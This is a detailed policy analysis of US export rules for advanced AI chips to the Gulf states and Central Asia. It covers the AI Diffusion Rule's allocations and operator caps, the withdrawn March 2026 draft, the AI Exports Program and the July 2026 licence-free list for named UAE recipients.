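These percentages favoured the largest companies. An operator with the equivalent of a million H100s could put 70,000 of them in Saudi Arabia, compared with 7,000 for an operator with 100,000. Above about 713,000 H100s, a company's 7% was larger than Saudi Arabia's national allocation. A company at its limit needed just over 13 GPUs elsewhere for each one it placed in Saudi Arabia, so its Gulf sites could grow only as fast as its computing capacity elsewhere.

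Gulf companies would have found it hard to take part in these projects as operators. If a universal operator owned the chips and another company ran them, that company also needed universal approval, which no Gulf company could get. An Emirati firm could have supplied the land, building and power for an American company's cluster but, on the wording of the regulation, could not have run the servers.

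### National operators

A company from the Gulf or Central Asia could instead apply to become a "national validated end user". Each approval covered one country, so an Emirati operator that wanted to build in Kazakhstan needed a second approval. Each approval also capped the chips that the company could install in that country.

| Period | Cap per company and country (million TPP) | Approximate H100s | Approximate B200s |
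|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633.00 | 40,000 | 17,600 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 949.50 | 60,000 | 26,400 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1,266.00 | 80,000 | 35,200 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.50 | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899.00 | 120,000 | 52,800 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2,690.25 | 170,000 | 74,700 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3,481.50 | 220,000 | 96,700 |
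| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 118,700 |
| 2027 | 5,064.00 | 320,000 | 140,700 |

The caps are cumulative. A company with 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 could add 20,000 in the next quarter, not 120,000.

From the second quarter of 2026, one operator's cap would have risen by about 791 million TPP every quarter, slightly more than a country's entire three-year allocation. Several national operators could also work in the same country, each with a full cap. Each cap would have grown eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, while the country allocation stayed fixed. BIS clearly wanted large projects to go through approved operators.

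National status was harder to get than universal status. For universal applications, BIS promised to decide complete submissions within 30 days, "as appropriate", and to add no requirements beyond the published ones. It set no such deadline for national applications and kept the right to impose extra conditions depending on the country. The applicant's government also needed an arrangement with the United States. BIS could withdraw the approval if either government ended that arrangement, so a Gulf company could have lost its status over a diplomatic dispute unrelated to its conduct.

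### The conditions for approval

Both kinds of operator had to accept roughly the same rules, which run to 19 numbered paragraphs. The main ones were these:

- Data centres had to meet the security standard that the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems (FedRAMP High), and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year.
- Server rooms could have no windows. Each site needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.
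- The operator had to vet staff with unescorted access and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, army or intelligence services of Macau or a D:5 country.
- It had to be free of ownership, control or influence connected with Macau or a D:5 country. It also had to report almost any shares or debt held by investors from those places.
- Neither the operator nor its parents and subsidiaries could have ties to the military or military-intelligence bodies named in US export rules, including through joint research.
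- It had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or advanced networking equipment from companies based in Macau or a D:5 country, including China. The same applied to equipment and services on a US telecoms blacklist that includes Huawei and ZTE.
- It could not let its chips support censorship, unlawful surveillance or other human rights abuses.
- Twice a year it had to account to BIS for its chips, and BIS could inspect its sites and records.

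National operators also had to give BIS a list of their customers and explain how they could prove the chips were still in the country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby.

Operators had until 15 January 2026 to meet the main data-centre, cybersecurity and staffing standards, but the other conditions had no grace period. The equipment condition would have been awkward for telecoms groups in both regions, many of which had built their networks with Huawei.

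Even an approved operator could not train an unpublished model with more than 10²⁶ operations in a Tier 2 country without BIS's permission, or rent chips to a company from a Tier 2 country for that purpose. It could rent out chips for running models. It could store the weights of a model above that threshold (the numbers the model learns in training) in a Tier 2 country only at a secure site owned or operated by a company from a favoured country. It could adapt such a model if this took no more than a quarter of the operations used in its original training. A Gulf company could therefore have owned and run 320,000 H100s, one of the world's larger clusters, without the right to train a leading unpublished model on it or store one there.

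### An example: Qatar at the end of 2025

Suppose BIS had enforced the rule and by December 2025 six buyers in Qatar wanted B200s. An American cloud company with universal approval owns chips totalling 8 billion TPP worldwide. A Qatari company has national approval. A gas producer, a telecoms company and a bank have neither approval and apply for licences in that order. A university needs only 700 GPUs.

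| Buyer | B200s | Million TPP | Limit that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud company | 15,555 | 560 | 7% of its own worldwide total |
| Qatari national operator | 43,958 | 1,582 | Its own cap for Qatar |
| Gas producer | 9,000 | 324 | Qatar's allocation |
| Telecoms company | 8,000 | 288 | Qatar's allocation |
| Bank | 4,944 | 178 | What is left of Qatar's allocation |
| University | 700 | 25 | Its own annual small-purchase limit |

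Together they could install about 82,000 B200s, and only a little over a quarter of these would use Qatar's allocation.

The bank had wanted 6,000. It could rent the rest from the national operator or the American company, since BIS did not limit ordinary rentals. It could also wait for the Qatari government to negotiate a higher allocation, or prompt those negotiations itself, because BIS invited applicants to name the officials it should talk to. Alternatively, the telecoms company could become a national operator. BIS's published answers described a similar case, in which a fictional "company ABC" gained national status, received its own limit and stopped drawing on the country's. BIS did not make clear whether the chips ABC had already bought under licence would be credited back to the country's limit. If they were, the telecoms company's approval would have freed up 288 million TPP for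 the bank and others.

### The same ceiling for the UAE and Kyrgyzstan

With equal allocations, small countries received far more per person than large ones. The table uses rounded populations.

| Country | Population (millions) | H100s per million people |
|---|---|---|
| Kyrgyzstan | 7 | 7,100 |
| United Arab Emirates | 11 | 4,500 |
| Kazakhstan | 20 | 2,500 |
| India | 1,450 | 34 |

Population is a poor guide to demand. A full national allocation would draw roughly 40 to 80 megawatts, including servers and cooling, depending on the GPU. In May 2025, two days after BIS stopped enforcing the rule, the UAE and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5,000 megawatts. The allocation would have used one or two per cent of that capacity, and BIS has since licensed individual Gulf companies for more chips than the whole national allocation.

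Kazakhstan would have used little of its allocation. Its national supercomputer, opened in 2025, has a rated speed of about 2 exaflops (2 million trillion operations per second) at 8 bits. That is at most 16 million TPP, or 2% of the allocation, and would also have fitted within one year's small-purchase limit. The ceiling did not hold Kazakhstan back in 2025, though a commercial data-centre industry could have made it a constraint within a few years.

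The ceiling of 50,000 H100s would hardly have constrained Kyrgyzstan. At about $30,000 each, that many chips would cost $1.5 billion, nearly a tenth of the country's annual GDP, and Kyrgyzstan already imports electricity in winter.

The six Gulf monarchies and five Central Asian republics had a combined allocation of 8.69 billion TPP, or about 549,000 H100s. Unused national allocations might have attracted foreign investors, because BIS counted chips by destination. A Gulf investor whose home country had used up its allocation could have applied to build in Bishkek or Dushanbe. Shortages of power and network capacity would have discouraged most such projects, but it is odd that a policy against diversion gave investors a reason to move chips to countries with less experience of guarding them.

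### Why BIS designed it this way

BIS believed that any export of advanced AI, even to an ally, increases the risk of theft or diversion. But it also believed that the world would not get the full benefits of AI unless trustworthy foreign companies could obtain large numbers of chips, and that American developers might need large clusters abroad. A simple ban would have prevented both, so BIS chose to let the technology spread in stages. The largest clusters and newest models would be in the safest places, which would give governments time to understand each generation of models before it reached everyone else.

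In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a RAND paper, Heim (2025) explained the rule as an attempt to use computing power to influence how AI spreads. This was practical because chips are physical objects that officials can count, and a developer needs thousands of them to train a leading model. In Heim's account, the United States had three aims that seem to compete: keeping its lead and that of its partners, managing security risks, and letting useful technology circulate. The rule also positioned computing providers from the favoured countries to lead globally.

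The national ceiling was partly an incentive, since BIS wrote that the allocations would encourage companies to qualify as approved operators. A Gulf company that needed more than 790 million TPP could get several times that amount if it removed Chinese equipment, opened its records to review and allowed inspections.

The research firm Rhodium Group infers in *Silent Saboteurs* that Washington wanted to concentrate the training of leading models in the United States and trusted partner countries, and to lock other countries into dependence on American AI infrastructure. The percentages for universal operators support this reading. A rule aimed only at smuggling would not have needed to make Microsoft keep half its chips in the United States, since chips in Japan or Norway are hardly more likely to end up in China. The Carnegie Endowment's commentary *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to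 Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), published the day the rule was released, likewise treats the rule as an attempt to set the export and security terms of the whole AI market.

### The objections and the replies

Many critics asked why the United States was rationing chips to countries that were not its adversaries. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) calls this the surprising part of the rule and compares the 50,000 GPUs allowed to an entire country over three years with the 100,000 in a single data centre of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. (The article gives the national limit in A100s, an older and much slower chip, but 50,000 is the number of H100s.) The comparison leaves out the larger limits for approved operators. One national operator could have had as many chips as xAI's data centre by the end of 2025, and universal operators could have added more. However, these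 operators needed Washington's approval, so a government that wanted computing power under its own control could reasonably not have been reassured.

The chip industry objected to the rule on commercial as well as strategic grounds. In January, NVIDIA argued that the rule would slow innovation and weaken America's position. Microsoft, which stood to gain from universal status, warned in February that limits on Tier 2 countries would push them towards Chinese suppliers. In April, before the compliance date, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body, told BIS in its formal comments that US leadership in the technology drives both the country's economic strength and its national security (SIA, 2025).

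Harithas (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, thought the danger went beyond a choice between American and Chinese technology. He suggested that Tier 2 countries might form a bloc and chart a "Third Way". He also acknowledged the difficulty BIS faced. The web version of his paper, *The AI Diffusion Framework*, calls the rule "sweeping" and "interventionist" but also a carefully balanced equation.

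These warnings are more convincing over ten years than in the short term. In early 2025 the Gulf had few alternatives to American chips, because Chinese companies were struggling to make enough advanced chips for their own market. Most Gulf buyers would probably have accepted the American terms at first. Over a decade, though, a country that expects Washington to ration its computing power has good reason to finance another supplier, and the Gulf states have the money to do it.

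Partner governments objected to their ranking too. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in Tier 2. On the day of release, two European commissioners said they were concerned about the restrictions on some member states and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The ranking also conflicted with the EU's single market, since a German company with chips in Frankfurt could not freely sell them to a Polish one. This objection was weaker in the Gulf and Central Asia, where buyers already needed licences and at least gained a published schedule along with the new ceiling.

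The Center for a New American Security, another Washington research institute, endorsed the rule's security aims and argued that it could help preserve the American lead "despite its risks". CNAS (2025) warned that even a short pause in controls could lead to stockpiling and smuggling. But it acknowledged that the rule's complexity had worried partner governments, and urged officials to design any revision around what they could enforce. BIS would have had to monitor over a hundred national totals, a separate cap for each national operator in each country, and the worldwide chip holdings of every universal operator. Without the staff for that, it would have relied on companies' own reports for many of the limits.

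After BIS abandoned the rule, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) questioned whether controls on individual countries would work any better. Smuggling appeared in South-East Asia after the 2023 controls on the Middle East and Central Asia. Carnegie argued that if BIS restricted South-East Asia, smuggling would probably move again, perhaps to India or Latin America, and that officials tired of pursuing it might return to a simpler version of the three tiers.

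## The withdrawn March 2026 draft: licensing by size of purchase

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it promised a simpler replacement. Its early 2026 draft would have required US permission for almost all exports of advanced AI chips, to allies as well as to the Gulf and Central Asia, with stricter conditions for larger purchases. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026, eight days after the press reported its contents, so it never took effect.

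The public knows the draft only through leaks. Bloomberg reported it first, in *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026), and warned that the proposal could change substantially or be abandoned. On 5 March, Alper and Nellis of Reuters described a document they had seen. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), drew on Bloomberg and other outlets and gave the thresholds in GB300s.

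### Conditions at each size

| Size of purchase | Reuters (Alper and Nellis) | Bloomberg and others, as summarised by Fudan University |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 chips | Possibly a licence, with an exemption for buyers and exporters who accept technical conditions | A limited exemption, counted in GB300s or equivalent |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government | Probably US clearance before the buyer could seek a licence |
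| Up to 200,000 | Possibly visits by US export control officials as well | The same clearance, with inspections |
| Above 200,000 | Investment in US AI data centres or security guarantees | Host-government security assurances and "matching investment" in American AI |

The accounts differ most on the largest purchases. Reuters reported that officials were considering investment *or* security guarantees, while Fudan wrote that a buyer's country would have had to provide both. A rich Gulf state could probably have met either requirement, but a Central Asian government could offer guarantees much more easily than billions of dollars for American data centres.

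The number of chips a buyer could have had under the 1,000-chip line also depends on the unit. Reuters referred to "chips", but 1,000 H100s have a total processing performance (TPP) of 15.8 million, against 60 million for 1,000 GB300s. If BIS had counted in GB300 equivalents, as Fudan suggests, a buyer could have had about 3,800 H100s before reaching the line.

On that reading, the draft's terms on quantity were generous. A purchase of 100,000 GB300s is 6 billion TPP, which is more than seven times the AI Diffusion Rule's three-year allocation for a country and more than that rule would have let an approved national operator install by 2027. Neither account mentions a fixed national ceiling. According to *US withdraws draft rule calling for global AI chip permits* (Eastland, 2026), Washington would have decided large cases through negotiation, and approvals would have depended on agreements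 between governments and on how much computing power each buyer wanted.

For close allies, the draft would have been stricter than the AI Diffusion Rule, which left 18 partners largely unrestricted. Fudan cites the example of Nscale, a British company that planned to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 GB300s. Under the draft, Nscale would have had to open its European sites to American scrutiny. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration security official, told Reuters that the rule could help prevent chips from being diverted to China. But he thought the worldwide licence requirement was too broad and suspected that the administration wanted bargaining power over allies. His suspicion seems reasonable, because investment in American data centres does not stop chips in Riyadh from reaching China.

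Gulf and Central Asian buyers, who already needed licences, might have gained an exemption for small purchases. But they could have lost the presumption of approval that had applied to most of them since 2023, because the draft, as Eastland describes it, called for case-by-case reviews. If BIS meant "case-by-case" in its usual sense, approval would have become less certain even for modest purchases above the exemption.

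### The low-volume exemption

Reuters reported two conditions for the exemption. The exporter, such as NVIDIA or AMD, would have had to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have had to agree to use software that prevented the chips from being linked to others in a cluster.

The combined TPP of 1,000 GB300s is 2.2 times the annual limit of 26.9 million in the 2025 small-purchase exception. The advantage for training would have been smaller, because at 8 bits 1,000 GB300s are only about 1.5 times as fast as the best cluster a buyer could have assembled under the 2025 limit. That limit would also have allowed 80.7 million TPP over three years, more than 1,000 GB300s provide. Reuters described the draft's threshold as applying to an "installation" and did not report whether one buyer could have several installations or add to one each year.

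The software condition would have addressed buyers pooling small purchases, which the 2025 exception did not prevent. Training a large model requires GPUs to exchange results constantly over fast connections. If software blocked those connections between different buyers' chips, the buyers could not combine their chips into a large training cluster.

How much the software would have restricted an honest buyer depends on what BIS meant by a cluster. Thirteen GB300 racks (936 GPUs) fit below the threshold, and each rack works almost as one machine. If the software had blocked only connections to chips outside the purchase, the buyer could have trained a model on all 936 GPUs. If it had also blocked connections between the racks, the buyer would have had 13 separate machines, which are good for running and adapting existing models but much less useful for training a large model from scratch.

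Neither version would have stopped a smuggler from running finished models, because even very large models fit in a single rack. The monitoring would have mattered more against diversion, but Reuters did not describe how it would work. Fudan thought BIS might require chips to report their location, as two bills introduced in Congress in May 2025 proposed, and expected sellers to check that a customer had been in business before October 2022. Both were inferences from other American rules and proposals, not leaked terms.

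Exporters would also have had to keep monitoring every small customer, whereas the 2025 exception had mainly required paperwork. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which sell many AI servers, might have had to build their own monitoring systems or decline small orders from unfamiliar countries.

### Three buyers under the draft

Suppose a university in Tashkent had wanted two GB300 racks, or 144 GPUs. The order would have totalled 8.6 million TPP, far below the threshold, so the university could have used the exemption instead of applying for a licence. But it would have had to find a supplier willing to monitor two racks in Uzbekistan, and it might have been unable to connect them to its existing computers or to a partner university's cluster. If it needed those connections, it would have had to apply for a licence like any larger buyer.

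A Kazakh data-centre company that wanted 20,000 GB300s would have needed its government to give assurances, so its schedule would have depended on talks between Astana and Washington. Fudan also expected such applicants to have to disclose their business model and the customers renting their chips. The order comes to 1.2 billion TPP, about one and a half times Kazakhstan's entire allocation under the AI Diffusion Rule, so the draft would have made possible a project that the 2025 ceiling ruled out for a company without operator approval. The company could have started with 900 exempt GPUs, but expanding later would have been awkward if the software stopped it from connecting the old chips to the new.

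A Gulf state champion planning for 250,000 GB300s, about 15 billion TPP, would have been in the top category. Its government would have had to negotiate with Washington and perhaps invest in American AI, though Alper and Nellis did not report how much. The Gulf's richest states were well placed for such talks, since Saudi Arabia and the UAE had already agreed to invest in the United States as part of their chip deals, and Washington had required security assurances from Riyadh. The champion might also have tried to avoid the investment condition by ordering 199,000 GPUs or splitting the project between two state-owned companies. Fudan describes the limit as applying to a "single entity", so it would have raised the same problem of common ownership as the 2025 exception.

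### The withdrawal

The White House office that reviews regulations had listed the draft on 26 February under the title "AI Action Plan Implementation", according to Freifeld, also of Reuters. On 13 March the listing changed to show that Commerce had withdrawn the draft without explanation. A US official told Reuters that it "was always a draft and remains a draft" and that all the reported discussions had been preliminary.

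That description understates how advanced the draft was. Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026) reported that the text was BIS's sixth version and ran to 129 pages. It had left the Commerce Department, a step that requires the signature of the secretary, Howard Lutnick. Other agencies' comments were due on 12 March, the day before the withdrawal.

A disagreement inside the administration is the more likely explanation for the withdrawal. A White House official had told Axios that the draft did not reflect President Trump's position on export controls or his wish to promote American AI abroad, and an industry source called the draft "diffusion 2.0". A former official later told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected differing views on how to combine AI dominance with national security. Investors had disliked the plan too. NVIDIA's shares fell 1.7% and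 AMD's 2% on the day of the leak, according to Fudan.

### What returned later in 2026

The Commerce Department had responded to the leak by promising not to return to the AI Diffusion Rule and confirming that officials were discussing how to formalise the approach of the Saudi and Emirati deals. It has continued to make such deals without a general rule. On 23 November 2026 it agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company, QAI, and the rest are for data centres run by American companies.

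The Qatari deal resembles the draft's upper categories. The two governments negotiated the number of chips and the security requirements, including remote-access controls and customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance. The department also linked the announcement to a 2025 economic partnership that includes Qatari investment in the United States, though it did not make the chip sales conditional on a particular amount of investment. But the Saudi and Emirati deals came before the draft, so the resemblance shows that the administration kept its negotiating method, not that it revived the draft.

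BIS also used a quantity threshold in its rule of November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equivalent to 200 GB300s, to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. This threshold depends on who uses the chips, not on how many the buyer owns. The rule probably does not descend from the March draft, because the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule also ended any worldwide licence requirement, and BIS's summary contains no equivalent of the low-volume exemption or the anti-clustering software.

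### The American AI Exports Program

Three days after the withdrawal, the Commerce Department invited American companies to apply to a programme for selling AI abroad. The programme had a separate origin from the draft, though its timing made it look like a substitute. President Trump had ordered it in July 2025, and the International Trade Administration (2025), the department's export-promotion agency, requested public comments on it that October.

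The American AI Exports Program selects groups of sellers, called consortia, and helps them find customers, whereas a licence authorises particular exports. A "pre-set" consortium offers a complete package of chips and other hardware, data systems, AI models, cybersecurity and applications. An "on-demand" consortium forms for one foreign deal and supplies only what that deal requires (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026).

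Selected consortia can receive introductions to foreign governments, referrals for federal financing and priority in the review of export licences, but they still need the licences. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) states that selection does not guarantee a licence or a foreign buyer for the package. A Kazakh ministry that bought a package would therefore still have to wait for BIS to license the chips, though perhaps not as long.

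Companies from the Gulf and Central Asia can take part, but an American company must lead each consortium, and no member or local partner may come from a "country of concern" or be under such a country's control. A Kazakh firm could install and maintain the equipment as a local partner. In exceptional cases, the department can also let a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" provide the largest share of the hardware layer, or the AI models, in a package for its own country. A Saudi champion could do this in a package for Saudi Arabia but not in one for Uzbekistan.

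The agency had received 78 applications by the summer (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). In mid-November the department named 33 consortia, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM (IANS, *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push*, 2026). It now calls the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because a presidential order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official language. Applications for on-demand consortia opened on 30 November (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026).

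Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that the government might only approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. This risk seems greatest in the Gulf, where American companies already compete for rich customers. Central Asia is a better test of whether government support leads to new deals, since American suppliers have less business there and Chinese suppliers are well established. The selection rules favour proposals for markets where US support could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern.

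## Licence-free access for named recipients in the United Arab Emirates

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed to cooperate on AI. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote part of that agreement into the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Since 10 July, the UAE's government agencies, two Emirati AI companies and eight American companies have been able to receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence and in any quantity. BIS kept the licence requirement for every other buyer in the country.

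### The May 2025 framework

The main project under the agreement is the 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus, which is to start with a 1-gigawatt data centre, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' note *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). G42, an Emirati AI group, is building this data centre, called Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. The first 200 megawatts should start running in 2026, according to EconoTimes' October report *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

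Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary version of the agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of NVIDIA's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there. Neither government announced a figure. If all the chips were GB300s, one year's imports would have a total processing performance (TPP) of 30 billion, 38 times what the AI Diffusion Rule had allocated to the UAE for three years. A GB300 needs roughly 2 to 2.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so filling the full campus at 500,000 chips a year would take four to five years.

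In return, according to the White House, the UAE committed to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and as powerful as its own. It also promised to bring its national-security regulations closer to those of the United States and to protect American technology from diversion.

The agreement did not authorise any exports, so suppliers still had to apply for licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, about a third of what G42 had reportedly expected to receive each year.

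### What BIS changed in July 2026

BIS published its rule in the Federal Register on 14 July and backdated it to 10 July. The rule made four changes:

1. It removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4. Exporters can now use more licence exceptions for goods that BIS controls because of missile proliferation or chemical and biological weapons. For example, a manufacturer can bring certain drones to an Emirati trade show without an individual licence.
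2. It added the UAE to A:5, the group of close partners. Exporters to A:5 countries can normally use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a licence exception for sensitive goods that include some military items. In the UAE they can use it only for recipients that BIS has approved.
3. It kept the licence requirement for advanced AI chips. The first two changes would otherwise have ended it for most Emirati buyers.
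4. It exempted the recipients on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR, so exporters need neither a licence nor a licence exception to supply them.

The third change had an odd legal basis because it relied partly on a rule that BIS had otherwise stopped enforcing. For chips in the lower performance band, BIS rewrote the licence requirement to name the UAE. For the top band, which includes the H100 and the Blackwell GPUs, it used the worldwide requirement that one paragraph of the AI Diffusion Rule had added to the EAR, as Covington explains.

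BIS also wrote the exemption for listed recipients into the lower-band paragraph but not the top-band one. Covington infers from the preamble that it covers both. This is a safe reading, since the list refers to both paragraphs and the exemption would have little point if it excluded the top-band chips, which are most in demand.

Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that the rule mainly gave exporters more licence exceptions and left the underlying licence requirements in place. This corrected reports in some newspapers, days earlier, that military goods, satellites and AI hardware had become licence-free for the UAE as a whole. BIS did lift the requirement for AI chips, but only for the recipients on its list, so the UAE's move to A:5 does not help an unlisted Dubai company order GPUs. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for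 the UAE* (2026) likewise told clients that the practical benefit depends on the item, its user and its use.

### Who is on the list

| Recipient | Advanced AI chips without a licence? | STA for other sensitive goods? | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42, including G42 Cloud Technology | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
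| Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX (not on the list) | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
| All other companies | No | No | Not applicable |

The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors and grantees. The Emirati army can therefore buy GB300s without a licence, but the state oil company cannot. BIS did not define "government agencies", so the status of some public bodies is unclear. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, for instance, is a public institution that trains large models, and it might count as an agency or as a grantee. A supplier would be wise to ask BIS before shipping to it.

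The American companies' approvals cover all their subsidiaries, but those of G42 and Core42 have no such clause. BIS would have had little need to list Core42, which is part of G42, separately if G42's approval covered the whole group. G42's other subsidiaries should therefore assume that they need licences.

The American companies can also use STA to import data-centre security equipment such as thermal cameras. G42 and Core42 still need a licence or another exception to do so.

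Supplement No. 8 contains none of the conditions that the AI Diffusion Rule would have imposed on approved data-centre operators. It does not cap chips, require a security standard or make recipients account for the hardware twice a year. The large recipients are probably under stricter obligations than the list suggests. Morgan Lewis writes that certain Emirati companies had already set up systems to meet the American requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion that came with their earlier authorisations. But the public cannot tell whether those requirements still bind a company that no longer needs a licence.

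The list also leaves out many American companies. Anthropic and IBM, for example, would have to apply to join it or obtain licences for chips they wanted to install in the UAE.

### G42, Core42 and the April 2027 deadline

The approvals of G42 and Core42 expire automatically on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, "absent subsequent notice by BIS". BIS explained in the rule's preamble that if the two companies have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep their status, as any newcomer would.

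BIS did not define a US company, as Morgan Lewis point out. The phrase could have at least three meanings:

- *Incorporation.* The EAR's definition of a "U.S. person" includes companies organised under American law. G42 could meet this test with a new holding company in Delaware, which would change little about who runs it.
- *Headquarters.* BIS describes the eight American companies on the list as "U.S.-headquartered", so it may expect G42 to move its head office.
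- *Ownership.* BIS may want Americans to own most of the company. This would be the hardest test, because Emirati state investors own much of G42, and Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser, chairs it.

In July, G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan in *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). A minority sale would not clearly satisfy any of the three tests, but it might still be enough, because BIS has not defined the phrase and can decide what it means.

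The binding text offers the companies less than the preamble. It contains only the expiry date and the words about subsequent notice, and does not mention becoming American. Even if G42 moved its headquarters to Texas in March 2027, its approval would lapse in April unless BIS published an extension. BIS could also extend the approval with a short notice if G42 remained fully Emirati. The deadline gives Washington leverage over the company without committing either side to a particular outcome.

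If the approvals did lapse, G42 could probably keep the chips it already had, because the licence requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers, not to ordinary use of installed hardware. New deliveries would need licences again, so G42 has a good reason to receive as many chips as it can before April. Electricity sets a limit, however, because the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could power only about 80,000 to 100,000 GB300s.

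### MGX

MGX is a state-backed Abu Dhabi company that invests in AI, and Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs it. In the preamble's one sentence on MGX, BIS says it intends to "favorably review" licence applications involving the company for semiconductors and servers going to the UAE. The regulation itself contains no such provision, so Morgan Lewis advise exporters to assume that each MGX transaction still requires a licence.

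It is unclear what MGX gained legally, because most Emirati buyers had had a presumption of approval since 2023 and a favourable review sounds much the same. The practical benefit may be faster decisions, or a signal to licensing officers that their superiors want applications approved.

The sentence caused a political dispute out of proportion to its legal effect. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC story published on the day of the announcement, noted that MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with USD1, a digital currency issued by a company linked to President Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the decision and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its risks to national security. Suspicion that MGX had bought favourable treatment was predictable, because BIS named no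 other Emirati company for favourable review and did not explain its choice. The payment does not prove that suspicion correct.

### How other companies can join

Any company in the UAE, including a local branch of an American one, can ask BIS to add it to the list by applying for an advisory opinion. The company can seek approval for AI chips, for STA or for both. BIS judges each application by US national-security and foreign-policy interests, including the applicant's ability to comply with export controls and its record of doing so.

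The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to notify the applicant. This process is much faster than ordinary licensing, and the Departments of Defense and Energy have no formal role in the decision.

After a favourable decision, BIS has to start the process of amending the list, and suppliers still need a licence until the recipient's name appears there. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* likewise describes the licence-free treatment as covering only approved end users.

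### A test for each shipment

An exporter can work out whether a shipment of advanced AI chips to the UAE needs a licence in three steps.

1. Identify the ultimate consignee, meaning the final recipient in the UAE. It must be on the list, with approval for advanced AI chips.
2. Identify every end user, meaning everyone who will receive and use the hardware. Each must have the same approval.
3. Check the controls on end uses and end users in Part 744 of the EAR. If one of them requires a licence, the list does not remove that requirement.

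If the shipment fails the first or second step, the exporter needs a licence unless a licence exception applies. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) cautions that a recipient must be approved for the specific authorisation the exporter is claiming. BIS could in future approve a company for STA alone, in which case its listing would not cover GPUs.

| Buyer | Approved consignee? | All end users approved? | Licence needed under the list? |
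|---|---|---|---|
| A ministry, for its own data centre | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft's Emirati subsidiary, for its cloud service | Yes, as a subsidiary | Yes | No |
| A state-owned oil company | No | No | Yes |
| A local start-up | No | No | Yes |

Small changes to these cases can reverse the result. If the ministry hired a local contractor to house and run its servers, the contractor would probably count as the ultimate consignee or an end user, and the shipment would need a licence. If the ministry hired Core42 instead, the shipment would not need one, at least until April. If Microsoft installed a rack in the oil company's building for the company's exclusive use, the oil company would probably be an end user.

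An Emirati start-up or oil company that is not on BIS's list can apply for a licence, apply to join the list or rent computing power from a company already on it. Renting is likely to be quickest. A customer that buys computing time over the internet does not receive chips, so it does not normally count as an end user. The list thus gives other Emirati companies indirect access to the newest GPUs, while G42 and the American cloud companies keep control of the hardware and charge for its use.

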